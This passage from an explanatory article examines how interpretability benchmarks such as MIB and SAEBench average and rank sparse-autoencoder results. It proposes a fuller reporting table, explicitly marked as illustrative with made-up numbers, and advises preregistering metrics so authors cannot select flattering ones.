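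*MIB*'s second track tests whether a method can locate a particular variable, such as the answer to a multiple-choice question, inside the model. It reports each method's average score over layers and its score at the best layer, and these can also rank methods differently. For the answer variable in Gemma-2 on easy science questions, a method that learns new directions scored 88% on average and 94% at its best layer, while a method that only selects existing neurons scored 82% and 99%. This track discards every example the model gets wrong, so it can't show whether a method explains the model's errors.

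The published tables give one number per cell and omit the scores for individual prompts. *MIB* also keeps a private test set, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test. Outsiders can't check individual prompts in that set, but they can in the public test set.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to publishing separate scores. It doesn't combine its eight metrics into one number, because the weights would be arbitrary and the metrics differ in scale and noise. But each metric is still an average. The original probing score averages results on 35 yes-or-no tasks. The interpretability score averages over 1,000 latents that fire at least sometimes, so a feature without a latent can't lower it.

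Counting the metrics on which a method wins can again reduce the comparison to a single number. According to Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* page, Matryoshka SAEs perform best on five of the eight metrics. Those five include spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, which Chanin's audit recommends dropping. Without them, Matryoshka SAEs would be best on three of six.

The underlying results are public, at least for the benchmark's own SAEs. The software's page, PyPI's *SAE Bench*, links to the results for all of them, and the files contain more than the averages. One file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, covers a Matryoshka SAE with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B. Its mean accuracy with one latent per concept is 0.71. The table shows the five professions in the first dataset, with the numbers the file uses for them:

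| Profession | Best single latent | Best single activation value | Probe on all activation values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

On average, the best latent beats the best single activation value by 12 points, but nearly all of that gap comes from professions 2 and 9. For the other three, the best latent is no better than the best activation value, although the probes show that the model represents all five professions clearly. Anyone can plot a coverage curve from these files, but the files only give results for each concept, not for individual texts.

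Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report means for synthetic data, but they also publish the model that generates the activations, so anyone with an SAE trained on those activations can score every true feature.

### A reporting table

The table below shows how an author might publish the invented comparison, with made-up ranges for five training seeds. Both SAEs should have the same number of latents and similar sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison at several sparsity levels, because many scores depend strongly on sparsity.

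| | Split SAE | Even SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Items scored | 1,000 features | 1,000 features |
| Latents, and average number active | 16,384; 40 | 16,384; 40 |
| Score, and its chance level | Best-match cosine; 0.14 | Best-match cosine; 0.14 |
| Mean | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Median; 10th percentile | 0.96; 0.16 | 0.64; 0.44 |
| Coverage at 0.8 (main result) | 60% | 20% |
| Range over five seeds | 57–62% | 17–24% |
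| Coverage at 0.5; 0.9; 0.95 | 60%; 60%; 60% | 80%; 0%; 0% |
| Coverage of rare features at 0.8 | 13% | 20% |
| Found by this SAE only, at 0.8 | 52% | 12% |
| Missed by both, at 0.8 | 28% | 28% |
| Scores for every feature | Link to file | Link to file |

The coverage curves belong next to the table. For circuits, the ratio of means replaces the mean cosine, and the mean and 95th percentile of the absolute gap replace the coverage rows. The write-up should also include the circuit's agreement with the model's errors and the most damaging removal that a search found.

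### Picking the flattering number

A table like this gives an author more results to choose from. Using only correct figures, the split SAE's designer could advertise the median, the interquartile mean and coverage at 0.8, and the even SAE's designer could advertise the 10th percentile, the optimality gap and the worst group.

The risk is greatest when the methods are similar. Chanin found that SAEBench's more informative metrics ranked four variants of one SAE design almost independently, with an average rank correlation of 0.08. If eight metrics ranked four equally good variants at random, each variant would have a 90% chance of coming first on at least one metric (1 − 0.75⁸).

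Authors can avoid this problem by choosing the main score, thresholds and subgroups before seeing the test results, and publishing that choice with a date. Burnell and colleagues also advise specifying the important properties in advance where possible and correcting for multiple comparisons. An author who notices an unexpected weak group should still report it, labelled as a later finding. Publishing every score lets readers check whether the main result depends on the choice of score. If the other scores are hidden, an author can still pick a flattering average in private.

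### When a ranking needs one number

Researchers can keep using a single number where they need one to sort a leaderboard or to maximise when tuning a method. It loses little information if one method's coverage curve is above the other's everywhere.

If the curves cross, the order of a leaderboard depends on what its users need. A leaderboard for people who edit models could sort by coverage at 0.95, and one for comparing training methods could sort by the mean. Either one should link each score to its curve and mark any two neighbouring entries whose curves cross. The split and even SAEs would tie on a leaderboard sorted by the mean, and users who saw the mark would know to look at the curves before choosing between them.
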